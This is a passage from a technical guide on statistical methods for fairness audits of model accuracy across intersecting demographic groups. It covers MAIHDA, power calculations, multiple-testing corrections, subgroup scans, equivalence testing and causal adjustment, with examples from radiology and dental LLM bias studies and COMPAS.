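Health researchers use a similar model called MAIHDA, short for multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy. "Discriminatory accuracy" here means how well a person's cell predicts their outcome, not the accuracy of an audited model. MAIHDA treats each cell as a setting whose members share some influences, much as education researchers treat schools. The tutorial by Evans and colleagues describes two steps.

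The first step gives each cell a random effect and includes no attributes:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + uⱼ

The uⱼ follow a normal distribution with variance τ², now measured in log-odds. The share of the total variation that lies between cells is

variance share = τ²/(τ² + 3.29)

The figure 3.29 is π²/3, the variance of the standard logistic distribution. The formula treats each correct or incorrect result as coming from an unseen continuous score with this individual-level variance.

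The second step adds the main effects of the attributes. Each uⱼ then measures how far a cell departs from the sum of its attributes' effects, so τ² falls. The proportional change in variance is

(τ² in step one − τ² in step two)/(τ² in step one)

A value of 100% would mean that the main effects account for all the variation between cells.

The tutorial applies this to diabetes in simulated data on 33,000 people. Sex, race, education, income and age form 384 cells, of which 37 have fewer than 10 people. A regression with every interaction would need 384 coefficients, while the second step of MAIHDA needs 13 coefficients and one variance. Adding the main effects reduced τ² by 92.2%, from 0.39 to 0.03, and the variance share from 10.7% to 0.9%, so additive effects explained most of the inequality between cells.

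Gaps between cells can be large even when the variance share is small. Suppose a typical cell has an accuracy of 84% and τ is 0.4, so τ² is 0.16. The variance share is only 4.6%, but accuracy is 70% in a cell two standard deviations below the typical one and 92% in a cell two above it. The share is low because most of the variation is between individual predictions. Evans and colleagues therefore recommend also looking at the range of estimates.

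They also suggest converting the random effects into probabilities. If the main effects give a cell a log-odds of 1.2, its predicted accuracy is 76.9%. A random effect of −0.3 lowers this to 71.1%, so the interaction accounts for −5.8 points. Like the 1.6 points in the running example, this figure is the difference from the accuracy predicted by adding log-odds, not the interaction contrast.

Either step can provide estimates for the cells, but Evans and colleagues prefer the second. It pulls small cells towards the sum of their own attributes' effects, which is probably closer to the truth than the overall average used in the first. They advise checking whether the smallest cells all belong to one minority, because shrinkage would then affect that minority most.

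MAIHDA also needs enough cells to estimate the variance between them. Van Dusen and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 20, so it would not suit the running example, which has four.

### Comparisons with ordinary interaction terms

Van Dusen and colleagues compared MAIHDA with a regression containing every interaction, using simulated scores on a physics test marked out of 100. They divided the simulated students into 20 groups by race, gender and whether their parents had a degree. They simulated about 1,000 datasets at each of three sample sizes.

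| Students in total | Average error, all interactions | Average error, MAIHDA |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.5 points | 3.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 5,000 | 1.7 points | 1.5 points |

The smallest cell, Black women whose parents had no degree, averaged 3.7 people in the datasets of 500. MAIHDA reduced the average error for this cell from 9.3 points to 4.9. It was as accurate with about five people in a cell as the other regression was with 20. But in cells with fewer than ten people, its estimates were slightly too low on average. The researchers trace this to the smallest cell, whose true score was higher than its separate attributes implied. In an accuracy audit, the same bias would overstate the model's accuracy for a small group whose true accuracy is lower than its attributes imply.

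The study covered only continuous scores and did not compare MAIHDA with a regression that has main effects alone. *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes* (Mahendran, Lizotte and Bauer, 2022) made that comparison for yes-or-no outcomes, using simulated samples of 2,000 to 200,000 people divided into 192 cells. The regression with all interactions often failed to produce an answer. For an outcome affecting about 15% of people, with categorical attributes, it produced one in only 17% of the samples of 2,000. MAIHDA was the most accurate practical method for interactions in small samples, but it did no better than the regression with main effects alone.

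Shrinkage leaves little of each small cell's own data in a MAIHDA estimate. In one simulated scenario with 2,000 people and the 15% outcome, the raw rate in a typical cell had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for MAIHDA. But the bias in the raw rates never exceeded 2.5 points in any cell, while the bias in the MAIHDA estimates was as large as 12 points, about the same as with main effects alone. With 5,000 people it was still nearly 12 points. In these simulations, MAIHDA gained its accuracy by accepting bias, although Mahendran and colleagues call it the "preferred unbiased method" for small samples.

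With more people per cell, MAIHDA and the main-effects regression can give quite different estimates. Mahendran and colleagues applied both to blood pressure data from 9,576 people, an average of 160 in each of 60 cells. For Black men aged 60 and over with incomes above the poverty line, the main-effects regression estimated the rate of high blood pressure at 76.5%, while MAIHDA estimated it at 65.3%. The true rates are unknown, so the comparison doesn't show which method was right.

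Leckie, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *The Statistical Advantages of Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy*, reach a similar conclusion mathematically. MAIHDA generally predicts cell averages better than the raw figures do, and its advantage is greatest when the differences between cells are subtle or the data are sparse. Auditors, however, are often looking for the opposite case, a small group with a large and unexpected problem.

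Shrinkage also doesn't prevent all false findings. Bell, Holman and Jones (2019) found in *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality* that it gave less protection than they had hoped, and some cells' random effects still appeared significant when they should not have. Rahul and colleagues also included MAIHDA in their benchmark of false flags.

### What the cell residuals mean

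Researchers disagree about whether the random effects from the second step, often called residuals, measure intersectional effects. According to Van Dusen and colleagues, Lizotte, Mahendran and colleagues (2020) argued in *Math versus meaning in MAIHDA* that MAIHDA's developers had mistaken the residuals for intersectional effects and had also misread the main effects. Evans, Leckie and Merlo (2020) replied in *Multilevel versus single-level regression for the analysis of multilevel information* that the model's fixed terms are precision-weighted averages over the cells, as in any multilevel model.

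The calculation below uses the earlier pattern, in which the model is less accurate only for women in B, with equal numbers in each cell and no shrinkage.

| Cell | Accuracy | Prediction from main effects | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in A | 90% | 95% | −5 |
| Women in A | 90% | 85% | +5 |
| Men in B | 90% | 85% | +5 |
| Women in B | 70% | 75% | −5 |

The interaction contrast is −20 points, but the residual for women in B is only −5. Men in A have the same residual, although the model is as accurate for them as for women in A and men in B. The poor result for women in B lowers the averages for women and for B, so main effects account for two thirds of the variation between cells even though the whole gap is at one intersection.

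The dilution is smaller when there are more cells. In a balanced audit with 32 cells like those in the diabetes data, a 20-point shortfall in a single cell would leave a residual of −15 points before shrinkage. Residuals are therefore a reasonable way to find cells that depart from the general pattern, but they don't measure the size of a problem specific to one group. A high proportional change in variance also doesn't prove that interactions are unimportant.

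Wilkes and Karimi later argued that MAIHDA suffers from collinearity, meaning that its terms overlap too much to separate, and recommended ordinary regression with interaction terms. In *Clarifications on the intersectional MAIHDA approach*, Evans, Borrell and colleagues (2024) reply that Wilkes and Karimi treated race and gender as varying between individuals within a cell. But everyone in a cell shares the same attributes, so the main effects can explain differences between cells but not within them. They also point out that the critics from 2020 came to favor the method. Three of those four critics wrote the 2022 simulation study, which recommends MAIHDA for samples of all sizes.

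That recommendation covers how to estimate each cell's average, but not how to interpret the residuals. In *Sociodemographic inequalities in student achievement*, Prior, Evans and colleagues (2022) found that differences among 144 cells of London students were mostly additive, but they note that such a result does not invalidate intersectional thinking.

In very small cells, a residual near zero provides almost no evidence about whether an interaction exists. With the tutorial's second-step variance of 0.03 and an accuracy of about 84%, the estimate for a cell of six people would give about 2% of the weight to the cell's own data. The residual would be close to zero whether the model was right about all six people or only three.

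## Planning the sample size and limiting false findings

An audit can miss a real accuracy gap if its test set is too small, or report a gap that is due to chance if the auditor runs many tests. The auditor can estimate both risks before collecting data.

### The smallest interaction an audit can detect

If a cell has n predictions and the model is right with probability p, the cell's measured accuracy has variance p(1 − p)/n. Converting accuracy to log-odds changes this to 1/(np(1 − p)). The interaction coefficient adds and subtracts the log-odds of four cells, and the variances of independent cells add up whatever the signs. The standard error is therefore the square root of the sum of 1/(np(1 − p)) over the four cells. For the running example, this is

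√(1/540 + 1/765 + 1/320 + 1/420) = 0.093

This is about twice the standard error of 0.045 for sex in the main-effects model. The two cells in B contribute 64% of the total under the square root, although they contain only a quarter of the predictions. Adding 4,000 predictions about people in B would reduce the standard error to 0.077, while adding 4,000 about people in A would reduce it to 0.089.

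Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%, which at the 5% significance level requires a true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero. The first 1.96 standard errors reach the threshold for significance, and the other 0.84 put 80% of estimates beyond it. The running example therefore has at least 80% power to detect interaction coefficients of about 0.26 or more in either direction. The separate effects predict 71.6% accuracy for women in B, and an interaction coefficient of −0.26 would lower this to 66.0%.

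With 16,000 predictions, the test would have only 13% power if the true coefficient were the observed −0.076. Reaching 80% power would take about 186,000 predictions. With 16,000, the test can detect an interaction contrast of about 4.2 percentage points.

These figures assume independent predictions. With 20 predictions per person and a correlation of 0.2 between the same person's predictions, the smallest detectable coefficient rises from 0.26 to 0.57. High accuracy also makes interactions in log-odds harder to detect. If the model were 99% accurate in four cells of 4,000 predictions each, the smallest detectable coefficient would be 0.89, because the test set would contain only about 160 errors.

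### Why interactions need more data than main effects

Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains the figure in the title with a simple design. Suppose N people are spread evenly over four cells, and individual results have standard deviation σ. The average gap between women and men compares two halves of the data, so its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

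The interaction compares four quarters of the data, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice that of the average gap. If the interaction is also half the size of the average gap, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the average gap's ratio. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the interaction needs 4², or 16, times as many people for the same power.

The running example comes close to this ratio. About 1,000 predictions in the same proportions would give 80% power to detect the gap between women and men, while detecting an interaction half as large with the same power would take about 18,000.

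A study with 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for an interaction half its size. When such a study finds a significant interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times the true value, because only exaggerated estimates pass the threshold. In the running example, a coefficient would have to be at least 0.18 in absolute value to be significant, which is 2.4 times the observed one. Gelman concludes that researchers should accept the uncertainty about interactions rather than ignore them, assume they are zero, or look for significant ones.

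The figure of 16 holds only if the interaction is half the size of the main effect, which here is the average gap. If the gap is 10 points in one group and 30 in the other, the interaction equals the average gap and needs four times the sample that the average gap needs. If the gap is 0 in one group and 40 in the other, the interaction needs no more data than the average gap does. A model that is less accurate only for women in B fits this second pattern. Because the required sample depends on the pattern, *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes 12 types of interaction and recommends a sample size for each.

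### Groups too small for a test

Some groups are so small that no plausible gap would be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates when this happens for gaps in the share of people who receive an unfavorable decision. If the overall share is 30%, a group of ten needs at least six unfavorable decisions to show a significant disadvantage. If the overall share is 90%, a group needs at least 35 members to show one, even if all of them receive unfavorable decisions.

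The same reasoning applies to errors. Suppose a model is 84% accurate overall, and the auditor tests whether it does worse for a group of six. In a one-sided binomial test, at least four of the six predictions must be wrong for the result to be significant. Even if the model's true accuracy for the group were 50%, the test would reach significance only 34% of the time.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports an experiment in which a planted gap of 15 percentage points was significant in about 9% of runs when the group had five people and in 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends publishing the smallest detectable gap and treating a non-significant result for a small group as unresolved. It also suggests looking for other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how the institution makes decisions.

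### A radiology audit with 288 comparisons

In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a patient's stated race or sex affects how often language models reach the right diagnosis. They collected 330 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology* and removed 44 involving diseases that differ strongly between the sexes. They wrote eight versions of each of the remaining 286 cases, one for each combination of race (Asian, Black, Hispanic or White) and sex (male or female), and changed nothing else.

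GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed every version from a written description of the images, and separately from the images themselves. The researchers used three prompts and ran each combination three times, producing 123,552 answers. A diagnosis counted as correct if at least two of three radiologists judged that it matched the published one. Accuracy ranged from about 24% for Claude with images to 82% for GPT-5 with written descriptions.

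The researchers used generalized estimating equations to compare the odds of a correct diagnosis. They compared all six pairs of racial groups within each sex, and women with men within each racial group. They repeated these comparisons for every model, prompt and type of input, and did not correct for the number of tests.

| Comparison | Tests | Significant at 5% | Expected if there were no differences |
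|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 216 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Sex | 72 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Total | 288 | 14 | 14.4 |

The number of significant results is almost exactly what chance alone would produce. Horiuchi and colleagues say they omitted a correction because the study was exploratory and they didn't want to miss possible biases. They acknowledge that this may overstate the bias, but still conclude that the models exhibited racial and sex biases. They also report that Black patients had the lower accuracy in four of the ten significant race comparisons, more than any other group, though chance would give each group an average of 2.5.

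By contrast, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, found far more differences than chance would explain. They used 22,281 chest X-rays to test a model that detects enlarged hearts. Its accuracy differed significantly in 8 of 17 groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, race and the angle of the X-ray, whereas chance would produce about one such difference.

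Many of the radiology comparisons overlap. With images and the basic prompt, Gemini was 28.9% accurate for Hispanic women, its highest accuracy for any group with images. Three of the 14 significant results compare this figure with those for White women, Black women and Hispanic men. All 14 came from six of the 18 combinations of model, prompt and input.

With such dependence, the expected number of false findings is still 14.4 if each test has a 5% error rate, but the actual number varies more because false findings tend to come in clusters. To measure this variation, the researchers could repeatedly shuffle the race and sex labels among the eight versions of each case, rerun all 288 tests, and count the significant results after each shuffle.

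Dependence also weakens the study's suggestion that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step, may reduce bias. The study made 96 comparisons for each prompt. The basic prompt produced ten significant results, a prompt asking the model to repeat and reconcile its diagnosis produced four, and chain-of-thought produced none. If the tests were independent and there were no real differences, 96 comparisons would produce no significant results only 0.7% of the time, but with clustering this would be more common. Testing the interaction between race and prompt would directly assess whether the gaps changed.

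The audit doesn't show that the models are equally accurate for all groups. For GPT-5 with images and the basic prompt, the odds ratio for Black compared with White women was 0.90, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.00. A test with that precision has at least 80% power only when the true odds ratio is 0.86 or lower, a gap of about 4 percentage points or more at 50% accuracy.

### Why separate tests for women and men don't test an interaction

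With images and the basic prompt, Horiuchi and colleagues found six significant race differences among women and none among men. They interpret this as stronger racial bias for female patients. But one effect can be significant and another not, even when the two are almost the same size.

GPT-5's odds ratio for Black compared with White patients was 0.90 among women (p = 0.0496) and 0.94 among men (p = 0.29). Dividing the women's odds ratio by the men's gives 0.96. If the two estimates were independent, the p-value for this ratio would be about 0.58, so there is no evidence that the race gap differs between women and men.

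Testing men and women separately can also miss an interaction. With written descriptions and the basic prompt, Gemini's odds ratio for Asian compared with Black patients was 0.87 among men, which was significant, and 1.10 among women, which was not. Comparing the two odds ratios in the same way gives a p-value of about 0.007, stronger evidence than either result provides alone. But the study's design allows 108 such comparisons between women and men, and chance would produce about one with a p-value that low.

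Both calculations are approximate because women and men appear in versions of the same cases. The researchers could test the interaction properly by fitting one regression to both sexes, with race-by-sex product terms and clustering by case.

### Correcting for the number of tests

With 20 independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, m. Holm's method is slightly more powerful and gives the same protection. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

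The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among the results it flags. It also sorts the p-values, but it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, then flags the k smallest. The table applies both methods to five invented p-values.

| p-value | Holm threshold | Flagged by Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Flagged by Benjamini–Hochberg |
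|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0100 | Yes | 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.011 | 0.0125 | Yes | 0.02 | Yes |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | No | 0.03 | Yes |
| 0.035 | 0.0250 | No | 0.04 | Yes |
| 0.300 | 0.0500 | No | 0.05 | No |

Holm's method limits the chance of any false finding to 5%, no matter how the tests depend on each other. Benjamini–Hochberg has more power but allows more false findings, and its usual guarantee requires tests that are independent or positively dependent in certain ways. The joint test described earlier also has a 5% false-positive rate, but it doesn't by itself show which interaction is responsible.

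None of the 14 significant results in the radiology audit would remain significant under either method. The smallest p-value in the study is 0.02, and Holm's threshold for the smallest of 288 p-values is 0.00017. Even if each set of six race comparisons were treated as a separate audit, the smallest p-value in a set would have to be below 0.0083. A joint test of race for each combination of model, prompt, input and sex would have reduced the 216 race tests to 36.

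Corrections reduce power, so the auditor should include them when planning the sample size. With a Bonferroni correction for six interactions, an interaction must be about 3.5 standard errors in size, rather than 2.8, to be detected with 80% power. Detecting an interaction of the same size therefore takes 54% more predictions. No correction can fix a test of the wrong hypothesis, as when Rahul and colleagues mistook separate effects for interactions in comparisons from their benchmark.

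### Bounds that hold for every group at once

An auditor may want a margin of error for each group that remains valid when readers look at all the groups together. Cherian and Candès provide this in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, using the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the test set with replacement. The basic steps are:

1. Calculate each group's performance gap from a target, such as the model's overall accuracy.
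2. Draw a new sample of the same size and recalculate every gap.
3. Record the largest change in any group's gap, after scaling the changes to allow for group size.
4. Repeat this many times and find the value that the largest change stays below in 95% of samples.
5. Use that value, scaled back to each group's size, as the margin of error.

Because the method uses the largest change across all groups, the bounds for every group hold simultaneously with 95% probability in large samples. Without the scaling, erratic results from the smallest groups would make the margins too wide for every group. The method also accounts for overlap between groups, such as women and women in B, so it is less conservative than the Bonferroni correction.

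This guarantee requires wider margins. For four separate cells, the usual multiplier of 1.96 rises to about 2.49, so the margin for women in B grows from 2.0 points to 2.6. For 32 separate cells, the multiplier is about 3.16.

The guarantee assumes independent cases and is only approximate in small samples. In one simulation, bounds designed to all hold at once 90% of the time did so in 84% of trials with 100 cases and 88% of trials with 1,600. If the data include several predictions for the same person, the auditor should resample people instead of predictions.

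Cherian and Candès distinguish between certifying that a model performs adequately for a group and flagging a group for which it may not. They consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag, so they limit the chance of issuing any false certificate but use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for flags. They prove that this procedure remains valid for overlapping groups if the sample is large, the target is known in advance, and the outcome is binary, as the correctness indicator is.

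They applied both approaches to COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. With 90% confidence, its high-risk labels were correct at least 1.87 percentage points more often for African-American than for Caucasian defendants. Limiting false flags to 10%, they flagged nearly every group under 25 for a false-positive rate more than 5 points above average. They also flagged women, women under 25 and Caucasian women under 25 because high-risk labels were correct substantially less often than average for these groups.

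### Searching for the worst-affected subgroup

When there are too many subgroups to list, an algorithm can search for the one with the strongest evidence of bias. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) proposes such a search, called Conditional Bias Scan. The auditor chooses a protected class, such as Black defendants, and a measure, such as the false-positive rate. The method uses comparable people outside the class to estimate what would happen to each member if class membership made no difference. It then searches combinations of other attributes for the subgroup whose actual results differ most from these estimates.

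For an attribute with n categories, each step of the search checks at most 2n − 1 subsets of categories instead of all 2ⁿ − 1. With ten categories, that is 19 instead of 1,023. The algorithm can stop at a subgroup that isn't the worst one, so it repeats the search from random starting points.

Some subgroup will always look bad by chance, so the method uses a permutation test. It shuffles who belongs to the protected class, repeats the entire search, and records the highest score. After many shuffles, the subgroup found in the real data is significant if its score exceeds 95% of the highest scores from the shuffled data. This limits the chance of reporting any subgroup to 5% when class membership makes no difference. The test doesn't guarantee that the subgroup's boundaries are exactly right, and it relies on good estimates of what would happen without bias.

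Each protected class needs its own permutation test, so auditing four classes without a further correction could raise the overall chance of a false finding to almost 20%.

On COMPAS, the scan for false positives among Black defendants selected Black men. Among people who did not reoffend, 44% of Black men received a high-risk label, compared with 19% of other men. For all Black defendants, the figure was 42%, compared with 20% for everyone else. The gap is only slightly larger for Black men, at 25 percentage points instead of 22, though Boxer and colleagues call it "even more significant." The scan tests for bias in a subgroup, not for an interaction between race and sex.

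The scan can also find problems that don't show up in averages. High-risk labels overstated the risk for men aged 25 and over with up to five prior offenses, compared with younger men with similar records, but not for older defendants overall. In a later version, Boxer and colleagues also found significant intersectional biases in a model trained on German credit data.

### Interactions chosen after seeing the data

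Suppose an auditor with four two-valued attributes looks at the accuracies and tests only the most striking of the six two-way interactions. If there are no real interactions and the tests are independent, the chance that the selected test gives a p-value below 0.05 is about 26%. Readers would see only one test and couldn't know that it needed a correction for six.

Gelman describes searching for interactions as a common way to rescue a failed study. For example, researchers who found no overall effect of the menstrual cycle on women's political attitudes could still report an effect that depended on whether the women had a partner. An auditor can similarly search for a subgroup with an accuracy gap or choose groupings that hide one.

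Pre-registering a dated plan before anyone sees the results prevents this. For an accuracy audit, the plan should specify the measure, the decision threshold, the groups and their minimum size, the interactions and their scale, how to handle repeated predictions, and how to correct for multiple tests. The auditor can still explore other patterns but should report them as exploratory.

In *KAISEN*, the combination of race and insurance had the largest average gap in error rates, about 70 percentage points. The study reported this gap without a p-value and did not claim it as a finding because its plan was incomplete. The plan specified significance tests only for 15 single attributes and set no minimum cell size for intersections, whose smallest cells had 30 to 45 patients. Among the 15 attributes tested, the size of the gap was only moderately related to how often it was significant (rank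 correlation 0.56).

Alternatively, the auditor can search for interactions in one part of the data and test them in the rest. Cherian and Candès suggest finding subgroups this way, by fitting a regression tree to the first part. As before, all of a person's predictions must go in the same part. Splitting the running example in half would raise the smallest detectable interaction from 0.26 to 0.37. If the model is already in use, the auditor can avoid this increase by collecting new predictions for the test.

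### Testing whether a gap is small enough

A non-significant gap may mean that the groups are nearly equal or that the audit is too small to detect a difference. In a very large audit, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) therefore recommends equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to check whether the effects of two medicines are similar enough.

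The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable gap in either direction. The auditor then tests the assumption that the true gap is at least that large, using two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One checks whether the gap is above the lower limit, and the other checks whether it is below the upper limit. If both are significant, the auditor concludes that the gap is within the margin. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between the two limits gives the same result.

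The invented audits below use a margin of 3 percentage points in either direction.

| People per group | Accuracy | Gap | Ordinary p-value | 90% interval for the gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 86% and 85% | −1 | 0.004 | −1.6 to −0.4 | Within the margin |
| 300 | 86% and 85% | −1 | 0.73 | −5.7 to +3.7 | Not enough information |
| 2,000 | 86% and 81% | −5 | Below 0.001 | −6.9 to −3.1 | Outside the margin |

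An ordinary test would find a significant gap in the audit of 20,000 people per group but not in the audit of 300. Only the larger audit shows that the gap is acceptably small. Huang and Hooker use three similar verdicts, "Pass", "Fail" and "Insufficient Information", so that a company can't pass just because its sample was small.

The researchers applied their methods to quoted premiums from 34 car insurers in Illinois. In a test for rating factors that act as proxies for race, all 34 insurers had statistically significant results, but only 16 exceeded the threshold for a meaningful effect. The data covered ZIP codes instead of individuals and used inferred demographics, so they present the results as an illustration, not a definitive audit of any insurer.

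Showing that a gap is small can take a lot of data. If two groups both have 85% accuracy, an audit needs about 2,400 people per group for 80% power to show that the gap is within 3 points. In the running example, an audit of 16,000 predictions would have only a 29% chance of showing that the interaction contrast is within 3 points, even if it were exactly zero. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 34,000 predictions.

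Some tests use a margin but start from the opposite assumption. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests the hypothesis that a disparity lies within a tolerance interval, so a significant result is evidence of a violation, but a non-significant result isn't evidence that the model is fair. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, offer separate tests for auditors who most want to avoid false accusations and for those who most want to avoid missing violations.

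## Adjusting for other variables and asking what causes a gap

When an audit finds a gap too large to accept, the developer needs to know what to fix. Suppose the model in the running example is a speech recognizer and some of the recordings are noisy.

| Group | Noisy recordings | Accuracy, clear | Accuracy, noisy | Accuracy, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 92.5% | 67.5% | 87.5% |
| B | 60% | 90% | 65% | 75% |

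The total gap between A and B is 12.5 points. The adjusted gap, which compares people whose recordings are equally noisy, is 2.5 points. The other 10 points arise because noise lowers accuracy by 25 points and the share of noisy recordings is 40 points higher in B. A linear regression of the correctness indicator on "B" and "noisy" gives the same answer, with coefficients of −2.5 and −25 points. With logistic regression, the auditor should compare average marginal effects before and after adding "noisy", because non-collapsibility also changes the coefficients.

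The total gap measures how much more often the model is wrong for people in B. The adjusted gap estimates how much of that gap would remain if both groups' recordings were equally noisy. An audit that reported only the adjusted gap would hide that the model is wrong twice as often for people in B.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Whether to adjust for a variable depends on how it is connected to the group and to the model's errors. In the diagrams below, an arrow means that one thing influences another.

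| Type of variable | Diagram | Example | What adjusting does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | group ← variable → errors | The auditor recruited most of group B at a site with poor microphones | Removes a difference that came from collecting the data |
| Mediator | group → variable → errors | People in B can afford only poor microphones | Removes part of the gap that people in B experience |
| Collider | group → variable ← illness → errors | Group and illness both affect who gets into hospital | Can create a gap where none exists |

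Noise could belong in either of the first two rows. If it came from the recruitment site, the 2.5-point gap is the better guide to how the model will perform when people use their own microphones. If it comes from the microphones people own, users will experience the 12.5-point gap. The regression output is the same in both cases, so the auditor has to find out how the recordings were made. Ho (2025), in *Regression adjustment for causal inference*, likewise advises choosing adjustments from causal assumptions rather than from the data alone. To estimate a variable's total effect, researchers should generally adjust for confounders but not for mediators or colliders.

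Income often causes confusion. According to *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*, socioeconomic position at birth may be a confounder of racial gaps, because earlier social and historical processes shaped both. Income in adulthood is more plausibly a mediator, since race can affect a person's education and job. *Types of predictor variables*, part of an online textbook, warns that adjusting for a mediator can make a real disparity seem to disappear. It cites a 2020 study that adjusted for several variables and concluded that race was not associated with death from COVID-19. Other researchers disputed that conclusion.

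Colliders are harder to spot. Suppose a diagnostic model is right about 90% of mildly ill patients and 70% of severely ill ones. Half the patients in each of two groups, A and B, are severely ill, so accuracy is 80% in both. A hospital admits all the severely ill patients, along with half of the mildly ill patients from A and none of those from B. Among admitted patients, accuracy is 76.7% in A and 70% in B, because those from B are sicker on average. Among patients who are not admitted, it is 90% in both groups. Adjusting for admission or testing the model only on admitted patients therefore creates a gap.

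The weighted comparison by Pfohl and colleagues, described earlier, fails when a variable almost perfectly predicts group membership. If nearly all the noisy recordings came from B and nearly all the clear ones from A, the test set reweighted to resemble B would consist almost entirely of B's recordings. The comparison would show almost no difference, so noise would seem to explain the whole gap even if it had no effect on accuracy.

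### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers often list all the coefficients from a regression in their second table. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, describe the mistake of interpreting them all as the same kind of effect. Their example is a regression of stroke on HIV infection, smoking and age. They assume that smoking and age affect the risks of both HIV infection and stroke. The HIV coefficient measures the total effect of HIV. The smoking coefficient leaves out any effect that smoking has by making HIV infection more likely, so it measures only a direct effect. The age coefficient leaves out any effects through smoking or HIV.

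The speech regression has the same problem if noise is a mediator. The coefficient of −25 is the total effect of noise, provided nothing unmeasured affects both noise and errors. The coefficient of −2.5 is only the part of B's gap that doesn't come from noise. A reader who compared the two would conclude that noise matters ten times as much as group membership, although the total gap between the groups is half as large as the effect of noise.

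An unmeasured variable can bias some coefficients and not others. Westreich and Greenland consider one that affects both smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient is still valid, but the smoking coefficient is confounded. The age coefficient is also biased, because smoking is a collider between age and the unmeasured variable.

Interaction terms have a similar weakness. In the stroke example, the effect of HIV might differ between smokers and non-smokers only because the two groups differ in the unmeasured variable. Quitting smoking would not then change the effect of HIV. In an audit, the gap between women and men might be larger in noisy recordings because those recordings also come from older phones. Filtering out the noise might then not shrink the gap.

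Westreich and Greenland suggest fitting a separate regression for each effect of interest. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that this is because a single regression applies the same adjustments to every variable in it. For the speech recognizer, a regression on group alone gives the total gap, and one on group and noise gives the effect of noise.

### Testing explanatory factors before demographic ones

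Herlihy and colleagues tested whether "benign" factors could explain differences in performance among their 32 cells of diabetes patients. They first fitted a linear regression to the cells' average performance using only the explanatory features from their structured regression, such as the average number of emergency visits. They then added indicators for race, age and gender, and used an F-test, the linear counterpart of the likelihood-ratio test, to check whether the fit improved. The table gives the p-values.

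| Measure | Explanatory features alone | Demographics alone | Demographics added to explanatory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | 0.005 |
| False-positive rate | 0.001 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| False-negative rate | 0.093 | 0.473 | 0.735 |

For accuracy, adding demographics still improved the fit after the explanatory features were in the model (p = 0.005), so those features did not fully explain the differences. This doesn't show that demographics caused the rest, because the regression used only five clinical variables, and two cells with the same average number of emergency visits can contain very different patients. The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the remaining gap. An auditor with individual records can run the same sequence as a logistic regression, which adjusts for each person's characteristics instead of cell averages, and report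 the gap before and after adjustment.

Herlihy and colleagues checked the method on four datasets with artificial model outputs, so they knew the true cause of each difference. In one dataset, the outputs depended only on how many diagnoses the patients had. Age seemed to matter when tested alone (p < 0.001) but, correctly, not once the explanatory features were in the model (p = 0.32). However, an interaction test on the same data wrongly found an interaction between age and race (p < 0.001). The interaction test was correct for the other three datasets.

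Herlihy and colleagues point out that a gap does no less harm when benign factors explain it, but that knowing about those factors helps developers design a remedy. In the speech example, the model gets a quarter of the commands from people in B wrong, even if noise explains the whole gap. If noise explains most of it, noise-reduction software would probably help them more than retraining the model on more of their voices.

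### Experiments that change only the stated identity

Real groups differ in many ways at once. An experiment can avoid this by giving a model the same case several times and changing only the stated identity, as the radiology study did with its eight versions of each case.

Saravi, Winkler and colleagues used this design with 705 dental X-rays in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (2026). They gave each X-ray to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 12 versions of the prompt, which produced 25,380 assessments. Ten versions combined one of five racial or ethnic labels with one of two sexes, another listed both as "Not stated", and the last omitted both fields. Every imaginary patient was 42, had private insurance and reported the same discomfort. The main outcomes were the invasiveness of the recommended treatment, its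 urgency, pain management, prognosis and the model's confidence.

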